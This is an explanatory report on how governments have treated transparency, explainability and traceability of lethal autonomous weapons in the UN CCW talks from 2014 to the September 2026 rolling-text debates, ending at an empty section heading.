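# States' positions on transparency in the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons

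## What transparency means in the talks, and the 2019 Guiding Principles

Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) are weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Governments have discussed them at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, mostly debating whether a new treaty is needed to ban or restrict them. They have also discussed the narrower question of how much a state should reveal about such weapons, and whether international law should require it to do so. A government's view on a treaty does not determine its view on openness.

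### The Convention, the expert group and legal reviews

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. A framework convention contains the general provisions, and five protocols cover particular types of weapon. A treaty on LAWS would normally become a sixth protocol. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a 2025 briefing by In den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the talks, lists 128 High Contracting Parties, the states that have joined the CCW. All the major military powers are among them.

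The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control* (Acheson 2019), written by a campaigner for a ban, calls this an "absolute veto" for every state over every decision. Even the length of meetings requires consensus. The experts asked for ten days of meetings in 2019 but got seven because Russia insisted on the cut, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Observers, such as non-party states, the Red Cross and campaign groups, can attend but have no say in decisions.

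In 2013 the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on the subject. Such meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, as the timeline in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* shows, and each produced a report for the parties. In December 2016 the parties formalized the work by setting up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all of them, which first met in 2017. The GGE also adopts its reports by consensus, so a single party can keep a sentence out of them.

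The GGE had no agreed definition of LAWS in its early years. The characterisation at the start of this section follows the GGE's *Rolling text* (2025), one of a series of drafts that the Chair began circulating in 2024, where it was still provisional. In 2018 some delegations held that the weapons under discussion already existed, while others wanted to exclude existing weapons. This disagreement affects transparency because a government that regards LAWS as future weapons has little to disclose about them.

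The easiest thing for a state to disclose would be its legal review, in which it checks whether it can use a new weapon lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires the Protocol's parties to make this check when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, but they do not have to show anyone the result. Article 36 (2016), a disarmament organisation that shares its name with the provision, explained that states see this confidentiality as important to military advantage, though they may choose to describe their procedures. No international body oversees the reviews, and states have not agreed on a standard for conducting them.

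### Three kinds of transparency

Delegates in Geneva use "transparency" for at least three things, and it helps to keep them apart.

Transparency of the weapon means that the people responsible for a system can understand and reconstruct what it did. The GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) describes one weapon that delegations discussed, an anti-tank artillery system whose users select only the target area. The warhead carries two munitions, each with heat and radar sensors that can scan an area 200 metres across. If the sensors detect a target, the warhead activates; otherwise it self-destructs. Nobody can recall the munitions after release. If one hit a bus, an investigator would want to know what the sensors had registered and why the munition had treated the bus as a tank.

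Transparency between states means governments telling one another about their weapons, legal reviews, policies and incidents. Australia did this in August 2018 when it gave the GGE a paper describing its review process. The presenter of the anti-tank system also did this by telling those present that the system had passed legal reviews in two states.

Openness of the talks refers to whether outsiders can attend and follow the meetings. The UN Office at Geneva (UNOG) put a recording of the 15 November 2017 session online, titled *Group of Governmental Experts of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW* (2017), and listeners can jump from one speaker to the next.

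In practice, a state can easily be transparent in one sense but not in another. Its army could log everything its weapons do, for its own investigators, without showing the logs to any foreign government.

Four further terms describe the weapon itself. Explainability is how well people can understand why a system produced a given result. In the example, this means understanding why that pattern of heat and radar signals counted as a tank. Traceability is how well people can follow the result back through records to data, design choices and human decisions, including who chose the area and on what information. A predictable weapon behaves as its users expect in given conditions, and a reliable one keeps working as intended. A reliable weapon may still not be explainable or traceable, since a munition might hit the right target in 99 trials out of 100 and leave no way to find out what went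 wrong in the other one.

Delegates nevertheless usually list the four qualities together. One suggestion from the 2018 discussions was that the GGE study human control with an eye to "reliability, predictability and explainability or auditability". Delegations also said that holding someone accountable after an attack might require a weapon's actions to be "recordable, auditable or explainable". The grouping makes some sense, because a commander needs a weapon to be explainable as well as reliable. The GGE on LAWS's *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) records some delegations' argument that operators and commanders cannot exercise proper judgement without sufficiently understanding their machines and the algorithms that inform their decisions. No military wants an unpredictable or unreliable weapon, as den Bosch observed. But explanations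 and records carry a political risk, since they can also serve as evidence against the state that keeps them.

### The Eleven Guiding Principles

In November 2019 the CCW's parties endorsed eleven Guiding Principles, which are annexed to the UN's *Final report* (2019) of their meeting. Ten date from the GGE's August 2018 session. Article 36 (2019) noted that the only addition in 2019 was principle (c). The principles can be divided into three groups.

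Principles (a) to (d) concern existing law and human responsibility. Under principle (a), international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems". Under principle (b), humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States should consider this across a weapon's whole life cycle. Under principle (c), the interaction between human and machine should ensure that any use of LAWS complies with international law. Principle (d) calls for accountability for developing, deploying and using such weapons, including through "a responsible chain of human command and control".

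Principles (e) to (g) deal with what a state does before it fields a weapon. Under principle (e), a state must conduct a legal review to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The wording closely follows Article 36 of Additional Protocol I without naming it, and opens by referring to "States' obligations under international law". This accommodates states outside the Protocol, such as the United States. Under principle (f), a state should consider physical security, protection against hacking, and the risk that terrorists acquire the weapon or that it proliferates. Under principle (g), risk assessment and mitigation should be part of design, development, testing and deployment.

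Principles (h) to (k) mostly concern policy and the talks. States should consider how the technology might help them uphold IHL. They should not describe it in human terms when they craft policy, and should not hamper its peaceful uses. The last principle affirms that the CCW "offers an appropriate framework" for the subject and balances military necessity against humanitarian considerations.

None of the eleven principles mentions transparency, explainability or traceability, and none requires a state to share information with another state. Principles (b) and (d) still presuppose some transparency of the weapon, because it is hard to see how a chain of command could answer for an attack that nobody in it can reconstruct. They don't specify how much transparency is needed or how to achieve it. Legal reviews under (e) and risk assessments under (g) produce information that other governments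 would like to see, but each state makes its own determination and decides whether to share the result. Principle (f) even gives states a reason to withhold information, since technical detail about a weapon can help others hack or copy it.

The GGE did address sharing elsewhere in its reports, in guarded language. In 2018 it concluded that states must develop procedures for verifying and certifying weapons "where feasible and appropriate", and that they should share their experience of applying them, "bearing in mind national security considerations or commercial restrictions on proprietary information". Its 2019 report similarly concluded that each state is free to decide how it conducts legal reviews, and that a voluntary exchange of best practices could be beneficial, within the limits of national security and proprietary information. These exceptions are wide and each state judges for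 itself when they apply, so a government could withhold nearly everything about a weapon and still comply with the text.

In 2019, some delegations called for greater transparency in how states conduct reviews. The Chair listed this call in the GGE on LAWS summary among the points that still needed clarification before they would be ready for consensus.

### Proposals for openness between states, 2017 to 2019

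France and Germany made the first notable proposal in a joint paper submitted to the GGE's opening session in November 2017 (listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). They proposed a political declaration, a public commitment without legal force. According to the GGE on LAWS's 2018 account, the declaration would affirm human control over the use of force and human accountability, "with elements of transparency and technology review". It could be followed by a code of conduct and further confidence-building measures, which are steps states take to reassure one another about their intentions.

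*One coin, two sides* (Pytlak, 2018), a report on the April 2018 debate, listed Belgium, Bulgaria and Luxembourg as supporters of a declaration. Italy was interested but open to other ideas, and Spain suggested adding a code of conduct. The United States opposed negotiating any document, political or legal, because it considered existing IHL sufficient. Russia doubted the value of continuing a discussion it found highly speculative, and cited the lack of a working definition as an obstacle. Austria, the African Group and the Non-Aligned Movement (a large bloc of mostly developing countries) wanted a binding prohibition instead. Some delegations could accept a declaration only as an interim step towards a prohibition.

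The United States and Russia disputed the need for an instrument, or for the discussion itself, but Pytlak reported no statement from either on the declaration's transparency elements, so their objections should not be read as a vote on transparency. The United States wanted no new rules, yet it argued for transparency of the weapon when it told the GGE in March 2019 that the new technologies could make it easier to investigate or report incidents involving possible violations of the law, according to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019). The United Kingdom rejected a pre-emptive ban and thought legal reviews sufficient to determine whether a new weapon was lawful, and it encouraged all states to share their policies on those reviews. Pakistan called such reviews insufficient.

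In a 2018 paper, Argentina compared the mechanisms that states use to review weapons they study, develop, acquire or adopt. It found that the weakest were those meant mainly for acquisition, which are common among countries that import their arms. These mechanisms may lack the technical and scientific elements of a robust review. Argentina's *Questionnaire on the Legal Review Mechanisms of New Weapons* (2019) invited all states to describe how they conduct reviews, as a first step towards a compendium of good national practice. The questions include whether the reviewers' decision is binding, whether the state keeps a record of completed reviews, whether it relies on another country's review when it buys a weapon, and whether it has ever rejected a purchase. To show that such exchange was not new, Argentina cited Article 84 of Additional Protocol I, under which the parties had already agreed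 to communicate the laws and regulations they adopt to apply the Protocol. It also presented the exercise as compatible with every outcome then under discussion, including a treaty.

Delegations agreed in 2018 that sharing national practice would be valuable, and heard that the quality of reviews was hard to judge when so few were public. In 2019 there were proposals for an annual reporting or review mechanism under the CCW. Another proposal was for a non-binding compilation of existing law and good practices, modelled on the 2008 Montreux Document on private military companies.

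The objections began when information-sharing came close to verification. In the 2018 discussions there was concern that verification of weapons reviews could amount to "interference in the national affairs of a State", though the Chair's summary does not attribute this concern to any country. The concern is serious for any government that treats its reviews as military secrets, but it does not apply to Argentina's proposal, under which states would describe their review procedures without disclosing their findings on particular weapons. An annual mechanism would have come closer to verification, depending on what states had to report and who examined it.

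### Why both camps could accept the principles

Governments that saw no need for new law gave up little by accepting the principles, which restate existing obligations. The GGE also affirmed the original ten "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". These governments had kept out the language they disliked most. Acheson reported that the United States, France, Russia and the United Kingdom objected to any mention of "human control", and principle (c) refers to human-machine interaction instead. There was no language on disclosure for them to remove.

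Governments that wanted a treaty could regard the Guiding Principles as a beginning. *Convergence?* (2019), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, notes that delegations in 2018 called the principles an "early harvest" that they could update as the work progressed, and that the draft report of August 2019 allowed the GGE to "further develop and elaborate" them. Human responsibility and accountability were now in an agreed document, and a later treaty could define them more precisely.

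France and Germany had their own reason to be satisfied, because they had proposed a political declaration in 2017. In 2019, as Article 36 noted, they presented the eleven principles as "a political declaration" through a diplomatic grouping called the Alliance for Multilateralism. However, the principles left out the transparency elements of the 2017 proposal.

The mandate for the next two years also accommodated differing positions. In August 2019 the experts could not agree whether to "consider" or "develop" aspects of a "normative and operational framework", a phrase that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) thought could mean either informal guidelines or a new treaty. They left the choice to the parties' meeting in November. According to Digital Watch, that meeting gave the GGE the task of "clarifying, considering and developing" the framework.

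## Binding rules or national good practice: positions from 2020 to the 2024 Vienna conference

In December 2021 the CCW's parties asked the GGE to consider proposals for possible measures on LAWS. Governments responded with drafts, which makes their positions easier to compare than those of 2018 and 2019. The *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) lists the options delegations discussed: a treaty under the CCW, a non-binding document, a clarification of existing obligations, a set of prohibitions and regulations based on IHL, and no further legal measures.

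Many governments explained their positions in more detail in 2024, when the UN Secretary-General collected their views at the General Assembly's request. The replies are annexed to his report, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). According to the Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, campaigners counted 58 replies from states or groups of states, of which 47 supported some form of prohibition or regulation. Such support does not necessarily mean support for a treaty, since even the American-led proposal contains prohibitions. The Association named China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among the states that opposed a treaty or were undecided.

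### The United States and its allies

Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States argued for national good practice in *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (Australia et al., 2022). Much of the paper repeats language the GGE had already agreed, including the Guiding Principles. It recommends rigorous testing, training, controls that operators can readily understand, and the reporting and investigation of incidents that may involve violations. In the last section, the six states say they "intend to" share their national policies and experiences voluntarily, with the usual exceptions for national security and commercial secrets.

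A year later the same six governments submitted *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (Australia et al., 2023), which read more like a treaty. Under these articles, states must not design autonomous weapons to target civilians, for example, or to conduct attacks for which commanders and operators would not be responsible. They may develop such weapons only if people can anticipate and control the effects as IHL requires. Article 6 calls for "internal mechanisms" for reporting incidents that may involve violations, and for investigations. But Article 7 provides that the articles create no legal obligation, and none of the seven provides for states to share information with one another. The voluntary exchange of 2022 had dropped out of the main text, probably because the sponsors wanted to spell out what IHL already requires, and IHL does not require governments to disclose their weapons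 policies. By 2024 Poland and the three Baltic states had joined as sponsors (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*).

The United States gave the fullest argument against new law in its 2024 submission. It argued that IHL places duties on people and states, not on machines, and does not forbid weapons that select their own targets. Armed forces, it said, have used such weapons for decades without legal controversy, such as the Patriot missile defence system. It also argued that new bans could hold back precise "smart" weapons and leave armies with "dumb" ones that put civilians at greater risk. The United States refuses to use the term "meaningful human control" because an operator can control a weapon while exercising little judgement, for example by reflexively pressing a button to approve each strike. Not all its allies share this objection,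 and the United Kingdom's reply accepts meaningful human control as a goal. Canada questioned a treaty on different grounds, saying it was unclear which gaps in existing law one would fill.

Other governments thought good practice left too much to each state. Stop Killer Robots' *Growing Consensus on Policy at UN Discussions on AWS* (2022) reported scepticism about non-binding principles at the June 2022 informal meetings. In 2024 several states told the Secretary-General that voluntary initiatives could serve only as interim measures until negotiations on a treaty. The argument that smart weapons' precision spares civilians is also hard to verify, because it depends on how the weapons perform in the field. Other governments cannot judge that without test results or incident records, which neither allied paper obliges anyone to share.

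### What American policy makes transparent, and to whom

The United States said in its submission that it had released the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, its ethical principles for AI and a Responsible AI Toolkit, partly to "encourage transparency internationally". These documents describe how the Pentagon intends to develop and use weapons, but they do not include the outcome of any particular legal review.

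In February 2023 the United States also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which is not legally binding and is separate from the CCW. Its ten measures cover all military uses of AI. Under one of them, states should develop military AI with methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation that their own defence personnel can inspect and audit. States that endorse the Declaration also commit to releasing appropriate information about how they implement it, but each state decides what is appropriate.

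Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's internal policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012, before the UN debate began, and the definition in the 2023 version reappeared in the allies' draft articles, according to *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The 2023 Directive requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Like the Declaration, it treats transparency as owed to relevant personnel, who should be able to audit and explain the technology.

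This kind of transparency concerns the weapon itself, and it can be demanding. A Pentagon investigator should be able to trace the data and design choices behind an error, but a foreign government whose citizens were harmed would gain no right to see them. It would also have no say in the policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite alone, as it did in 2023 and 2026.

### Russia, India and China

Russia wants neither a treaty nor a code of conduct. In its 2024 reply, it said it saw no convincing reason to restrict LAWS or adapt IHL to them, and it called talks on "rules of behaviour" premature. Its best argument, which resembles the American one, is that restrictions might make it harder to comply with IHL, because highly automated systems can operate in fast-moving combat with adequate discrimination and accuracy and avoid errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state.

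Russia accepts that human control is an important constraint, and says an operator or a higher-level control system should be able to change a weapon's mode or deactivate it. But it holds that each state should choose its own forms of control, which need not be direct. The forms it lists include greater reliability, limits on targets and area, and testing in real conditions. Russia also says that the official who orders the use of LAWS bears responsibility and should have adequate knowledge of how they work. This implies some transparency of the weapon, although Russia did not ask for explainability or for records that others could inspect.

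Russia's definition of LAWS would also limit what it has to disclose. It covers fully autonomous unmanned devices "other than ordnance" that carry out missions without any operator involvement. This would apparently exclude the anti-tank munitions that delegations discussed in 2018. The United States, by contrast, wrote its definition to describe weapons already in service, such as the Phalanx gun that defends ships against missiles. If both governments promised to report on all their LAWS, the United States would have to include existing weapons, while Russia might have nothing to report.

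The State of Palestine pointed out a related loophole. If an operator had to press a key after activation, a manufacturer could call this human intervention and claim that the weapon is not autonomous, even if the operator gave no thought to the consequences. Palestine therefore asked that a "nominal human input" not count as human intervention. Russia's phrase "without any involvement" would be especially easy to exploit in this way.

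On legal reviews, Russia pointed out that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I "does not impose an obligation on States to make their results public". It saw no need for a universal review mechanism, but did not object to a voluntary exchange of best practices that respected national security and trade secrets. This stated position is close to the allies' position of 2022, but the United States pointed to policies it had published and presented their publication as a contribution to openness, whereas Russia offered no comparable documents.

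India was less categorical about a treaty. In its reply in the UN Secretary-General's report, India asked the GGE to prioritize definitions and to build the group's existing conclusions into the elements of any possible instrument, "without prejudging its nature". On that reasoning a binding instrument would be premature, though India did not rule one out. It regarded the CCW as the right forum because the Convention balances military necessity against humanitarian concerns and has brought together legal, military and technical expertise. It opposed parallel mandates elsewhere and reminded others that states "inhabit differing security realities".

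Because the GGE decides by consensus, it may never reach an agreement. Several states complained to the Secretary-General about slow progress, and several saw advantages in more inclusive forums. In 2025 the GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch, argued that a quick agreement with little support among the main military powers would be worth less than a later one that included them.

In its reply, India endorsed openness more strongly than the United States or Russia did, calling transparency and confidence-building measures "critical" for addressing concerns about LAWS. But it did not name any such measures, and the only exchange it mentioned was the voluntary sharing of best practices that the GGE had encouraged in 2023. The Secretary-General's summary made the weaker claim that these measures "could play a role".

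China, by contrast, proposed sorting LAWS into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" systems and considering a legal instrument to prohibit the unacceptable ones, modelled on the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. Like India, it wanted definitions agreed first and the CCW as the forum. Its reply did not propose exchanging information about weapons or reviews, so its openness to a treaty does not show where it stood on transparency.

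### Austria's proposal for a treaty

Austria argued that existing law applies fully to autonomous weapons but is not developed enough to deal with them. Greater autonomy can make it unclear who is responsible for an attack, and the weapons may spread to armed groups and be used in policing. Austria wanted treaty negotiations to finish by 2026, the deadline that the Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross had proposed in October 2023.

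The two-tier treaty would prohibit weapons whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or control, and weapons that select and attack people in ways that violate human dignity. It would regulate all others to keep them under meaningful human control. Austria holds that this control requires a functional understanding of the weapon, an assessment of the setting, and limits on such things as the duration and area of use. Those who authorize force must be able to explain and predict its foreseeable effects.

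Austria made transparency of the weapon a condition of legality, so a weapon that nobody could explain would be unlawful even if it usually hit the right target. The United States did not make explainability a separate legal test, but its draft articles would lead to a similar result because they also require effects that people can anticipate and control.

On transparency between states, Austria called for an international framework with "regular review" of how governments implement the rules. This would presumably require some form of reporting, but Austria's reply did not specify what states would have to report. Ireland, drawing on a joint paper with nine other states, including Austria and Canada, recommended rigorous documentation of the datasets used in autonomous weapons to improve traceability and transparency. Canada also sponsored the allies' draft articles, so better records had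 support on both sides of the disagreement over a treaty.

### Draft Protocol VI and the regional declarations

The most far-reaching proposal on openness, *Draft Protocol VI* (Argentina et al., 2022), came from states with little stake in building such weapons. It lists eleven sponsors: Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Panama, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay. Argentina's 2024 reply also includes Peru and the State of Palestine in the original group. Chile, Colombia and the Dominican Republic joined later, bringing the total to sixteen.

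The draft would prohibit autonomous weapons that operate outside meaningful human control. Several of its provisions concern transparency:

- Article 3 requires each party to make rules for registering, tracking and analysing autonomous weapons, so that commanders and manufacturers can be held accountable.
- Article 4 requires each party to "be transparent regarding all aspects of the development" of these weapons across their life cycle, including its national review processes.
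- Article 7 establishes an annual conference. Each party would submit a yearly report on its compliance to the CCW's secretariat, which would circulate the reports to all parties beforehand.

The CCW's protocols on mines and on explosive remnants of war already provided for annual conferences. The duty in Article 4 was much more ambitious. "All aspects" seems to include technical details that no army willingly discloses, and the clause has no exception for national security. It also does not specify whether a state must be transparent to other parties, to the public or only to its own authorities. The next clause makes it voluntary to share information and good practices on reviews, which is in tension with a general duty to be transparent. The burden would also fall mainly on states that develop autonomous weapons, while most sponsors would have little to disclose. A government that rejects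 any duty to disclose reviews, as Russia's does, could hardly accept the clause as written.

The sponsors revised their text in May 2023. According to their joint reply in the Secretary-General's report, the new version would prohibit weapons that users cannot predict, explain or trace, and would limit the complexity of data processing so that people can still understand the system. The sponsors also borrowed some regulatory elements from the American-led draft articles, although the two camps disagreed about legal form.

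Argentina supported the protocol and also recommended political declarations, codes of conduct and shared military doctrines. It wanted states to develop common criteria for legal reviews, which would build on its earlier questionnaire.

Regional meetings gave the campaign for a treaty wider support. At a conference in Belén, Costa Rica, in February 2023, Latin American and Caribbean delegates called for a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations that would guarantee meaningful human control. The heads of state and government of 22 Ibero-American countries made a similar call in Santo Domingo the following month. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* counted 36 signatories to one or both communiqués and noted that Costa Rica regarded a CCW protocol as only one way to reach a treaty. The Santo Domingo text demands individual accountability and state responsibility but proposes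 no reporting or exchange of information. Costa Rica went further in its own reply, calling for transparency and explainability to counteract bias and asking that people be able to explain a weapon's actions afterwards.

### The General Assembly votes and the Vienna conference

Supporters of a treaty also turned to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Austria and 43 co-sponsors introduced resolution 78/241, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The Assembly adopted it on 22 December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, as WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* records. Austria voted in favour, as did the United States and the other five sponsors of the 2023 draft articles. Russia, India, Belarus and Mali voted against, and China abstained.

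The resolution expressed concern about the effects of autonomous weapons and requested the Secretary-General's report. It did not open treaty negotiations, so the United States could support it without changing its position. Russia and India objected to moving the subject away from Geneva. Russia's reply a few months later called a transfer to any other forum, including the UN, "counterproductive". Their votes do not show whether either government would share information within the CCW.

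Austria then convened a conference, "Humanity at the Crossroads", in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024. More than 1,000 people attended. They included representatives of 144 states, compared with the 128 that are party to the CCW. UN bodies, the technology industry, academics and campaigners also took part.

The Chair's summary, which Austria submitted for the Secretary-General's report, calls accountability "central to legal systems" and rejects transferring it to machines. It states that people must sufficiently understand the weapon, the setting and the likely outcome to judge whether an attack is lawful. Systems that nobody can adequately understand cannot, in its view, be under human control, so using them would be incompatible with the law. The summary also compares weapons with civilian technology, where countries have made rules on automated decisions that harm people without a human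 explanation. These points all concern transparency of the weapon, and the summary proposes no reports, exchange of legal reviews or other disclosure between governments.

Twenty states had associated themselves with the summary in the Secretary-General's report. They included Austria, Belgium, Ireland and four members of the Draft Protocol VI group (Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Peru), but not the United States, Russia or India. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots later counted 32 endorsements. The summary had no legal force, and the Chair presented it "without prejudice to the positions of States". Attending the Vienna conference therefore did not mean agreeing with the summary, though the endorsing states affirmed a commitment to work urgently for a legal instrument.

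The Secretary-General's report of July 2024 presented the various ideas on openness without choosing among them. It noted that several states found voluntary exchanges about legal reviews useful. Its list of possible treaty contents included regular reporting by states, a monitoring process and measures to investigate suspected violations. The Secretary-General repeated his call for a treaty by 2026 but made no separate recommendation on transparency between states.

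On 2 December 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United States and Austria again voted in favour. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against, while India moved from opposition to abstention. The resolution led to informal consultations in New York in 2025, open to states outside the CCW. The Geneva talks continued under a mandate of November 2023 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". In den Bosch used the New York meeting to explain the rolling text, the draft he had prepared to fulfil that mandate.

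## How explainability and traceability entered and left the rolling text, 2024 to September 2026

In den Bosch presented the first rolling text to the GGE at its second session of 2024. According to a United Nations account, he had assembled it from states' proposals and their answers to his questions, on the understanding that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". A provision could therefore stay in the draft for years without committing any government to it.

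The rolling text used four words for a weapon whose conduct people can foresee and reconstruct: predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The words dropped out of the draft in December 2025 and were back by July 2026. In September, all four disappeared again within two days.

### The drafts of 2024 and 2025

Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists full versions of the rolling text dated 26 November 2024 and 12 May 2025, with partial revisions in between. Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* (2025) notes that states had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, but describes the drafting as a chance to agree on the rules a treaty would need.

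In den Bosch issued the next full version on 18 December 2025. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that at an online meeting in January 2026, some observers noted that earlier agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. The December version also left out explainability.

The December text still contained some provisions on transparency of the weapon. Under these, states should ensure that people understand its capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects, through testing (including realistic simulations) and training for commanders and operators. States should also provide understandable human-machine interfaces. The text had no provision for finding out why a weapon attacked a particular vehicle, which a commander can be unable to do even with a general understanding of what the weapon does.

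The text "encouraged" a voluntary exchange between states of practice on legal reviews, with the exceptions for national security and commercial secrets that the GGE had used since 2018. The language on incidents was firmer. States "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of IHL, and to act on them. These mechanisms were to be internal, and the draft named no foreign government or international body that would receive the reports.

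The draft also let states keep small numbers of otherwise prohibited LAWS for training and for developing countermeasures, an exception that in den Bosch had taken from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. According to Acheson, one participant in the January meeting objected that he had left out the convention's reporting and transparency obligations. Without them, a government could have kept weapons it could not lawfully use and told no one.

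The GGE discussed the December text in Geneva from 2 to 6 March 2026. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that some delegations opposed concepts, above all human control, that they said do not appear in existing IHL. The United States proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Pakistan replied that safeguards should be judged by whether they meet the challenges of this century. Delegations resumed the same argument in September over the four terms.

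### The July 2026 draft

In den Bosch circulated another rolling text on 5 June and a draft final report on 7 July, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026). Paragraph 39(c) of the July draft recommended that the functions by which LAWS identify, select and engage targets be adequately predictable and reliable, and it also covered traceability and explainability. Stop Killer Robots welcomed the four terms as "reinstated".

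The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explained in its August 2026 *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* why it wanted to keep them. Another paragraph of the draft prohibited the use of LAWS whose effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. The ICRC argued that this paragraph and 39(c) together put into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. It thought the draft good enough to start treaty negotiations, though it wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

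In August, in den Bosch suggested removing "adequately", which he considered ambiguous, and making clear that a weapon's effects, as well as its operation, should be predictable. He knew that some delegations disliked the terms and that others thought them a condition of lawful use, and he asked both sides to look for a compromise instead of arguing over deletion.

### The debate of 2 September

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) contains the open debate. It is one of a series of speech-recognition transcripts that are not official records. The August changes renumbered the provision on the four terms as 40(c).

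Pakistan gave the fullest defence of the four terms, predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, calling them the "load-bearing connection" between human control and accountability. The draft expected people to judge, from a weapon's anticipated effects, whether using it would comply with IHL. Pakistan argued that they can do this only if the weapon is predictable and reliable. The draft also called for individual accountability and effective investigation, and Pakistan argued that neither is possible after an attack unless the designers have built in traceability and explainability.

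Brazil made much the same argument. Italy added that people who understand how a system reaches a result can find and correct its unintended biases. Austria called the terms safeguards and supported keeping them, but offered to adjust the wording. The Philippines accepted in den Bosch's suggestions for the sake of compromise, and said states were divided between those that considered IHL sufficient and those that wanted further guardrails.

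The objectors did not all object to the same words:

- Russia said it still did not understand what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how anyone would apply them. It offered to help define them, but would not accept a bare mention.
- India was willing to work on "predictable" and "reliable". It had reservations about "explainable" and "traceable", because they are not IHL terms, have no common interpretation and would have unknown consequences for weapon design.
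- Israel had serious concerns about the same two words. It also opposed a requirement that effects be predictable, which might suggest more certainty than IHL demands.
- The United States said that IHL contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon. Its alternative text kept only reliability, which states would assess through testing.
- China asked the Chair to delete "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" so as to respect national jurisdiction and avoid interfering in domestic affairs.

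Reliability thus met the least resistance of the four.

The terms' absence from IHL is a weak reason to leave them out of the rolling text. Norway pointed out that the GGE's purpose was to propose practical measures, and that the paragraph used the non-binding "should". Ireland called IHL "a floor, not a ceiling" and cited the CCW's amended protocol on mines, which contains technical specifications that general IHL does not clearly prescribe. The United States was concerned partly about presentation, and wanted the report to state existing law accurately and clearly mark whatever was not law.

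The complaint about unclear meanings had more substance. In the afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, the United Kingdom explained that engineers generally use "traceable" to mean that someone can reconstruct a system's life cycle, its data and the logic behind its outputs, not that a weapon can be traced back to an accountable decision-maker. Because the engineers' meaning is so close to explainability, the United Kingdom proposed keeping only "explainable". India, in the same speech in which it questioned "traceable", called for tracing and record-keeping throughout a weapon's life to keep LAWS away from terrorists. That would mean tracking the weapon itself, a third meaning of the term. Definitions could have settled much of this, and a speaker from Nottingham University offered one for each term the next day, about 24 hours before the GGE was due to finish.

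A third disagreement, over how strict the terms should be, looked easier to resolve. France said that total explainability may be neither possible nor necessary in weapons that use machine learning, and Turkey said the same of absolute predictability. Both countries, along with Australia, Singapore and Japan, wanted to restore "adequately" or a similar word. Norway thought the qualifier unnecessary but could consider it, and Pakistan said the next day that it was not seeking absolute predictability.

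Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, suggested a way around the dispute. It argued that other parts of the draft, such as the provisions on testing and on anticipated effects, already covered most of the substance, but not traceability. To cover that without using the disputed word, it proposed adding a sentence to the paragraph on incidents under which states should keep records, such as operational logs, sufficient to review how LAWS had functioned.

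### Legal reviews and incidents in the same debate

No delegation argued against the voluntary exchange of legal review practice, perhaps because it did not require any government to share anything. Pakistan considered the language balanced and did not want it changed in either direction. The United Arab Emirates insisted on the exceptions for security and intellectual property. The United Kingdom considered the exchange the most valuable part of the paragraph because it could build international confidence in the standards states apply. India proposed moving the provision to a separate paragraph that would apply to all states, whatever their treaty obligations on reviews.

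The paragraph on incidents was more contentious, although it too created no obligations between states. Russia called it an attempt to interfere in internal affairs and wanted it deleted. The United States thought it presented good practice as a legal obligation and asked to replace "must" with "should", which China and Turkey also preferred. Pakistan answered that the paragraph left the form of the mechanisms entirely to each state, and that customary law already requires states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations. The Philippines also rejected Russia's charge of interference.

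Pakistan made the stronger argument about interference, since the paragraph did not prescribe a particular institution or give outsiders a role. The American objection was narrower and harder to dismiss, because a duty to investigate serious violations does not necessarily include a duty to maintain mechanisms for every incident that may involve such a violation.

### The compromise of 3 September

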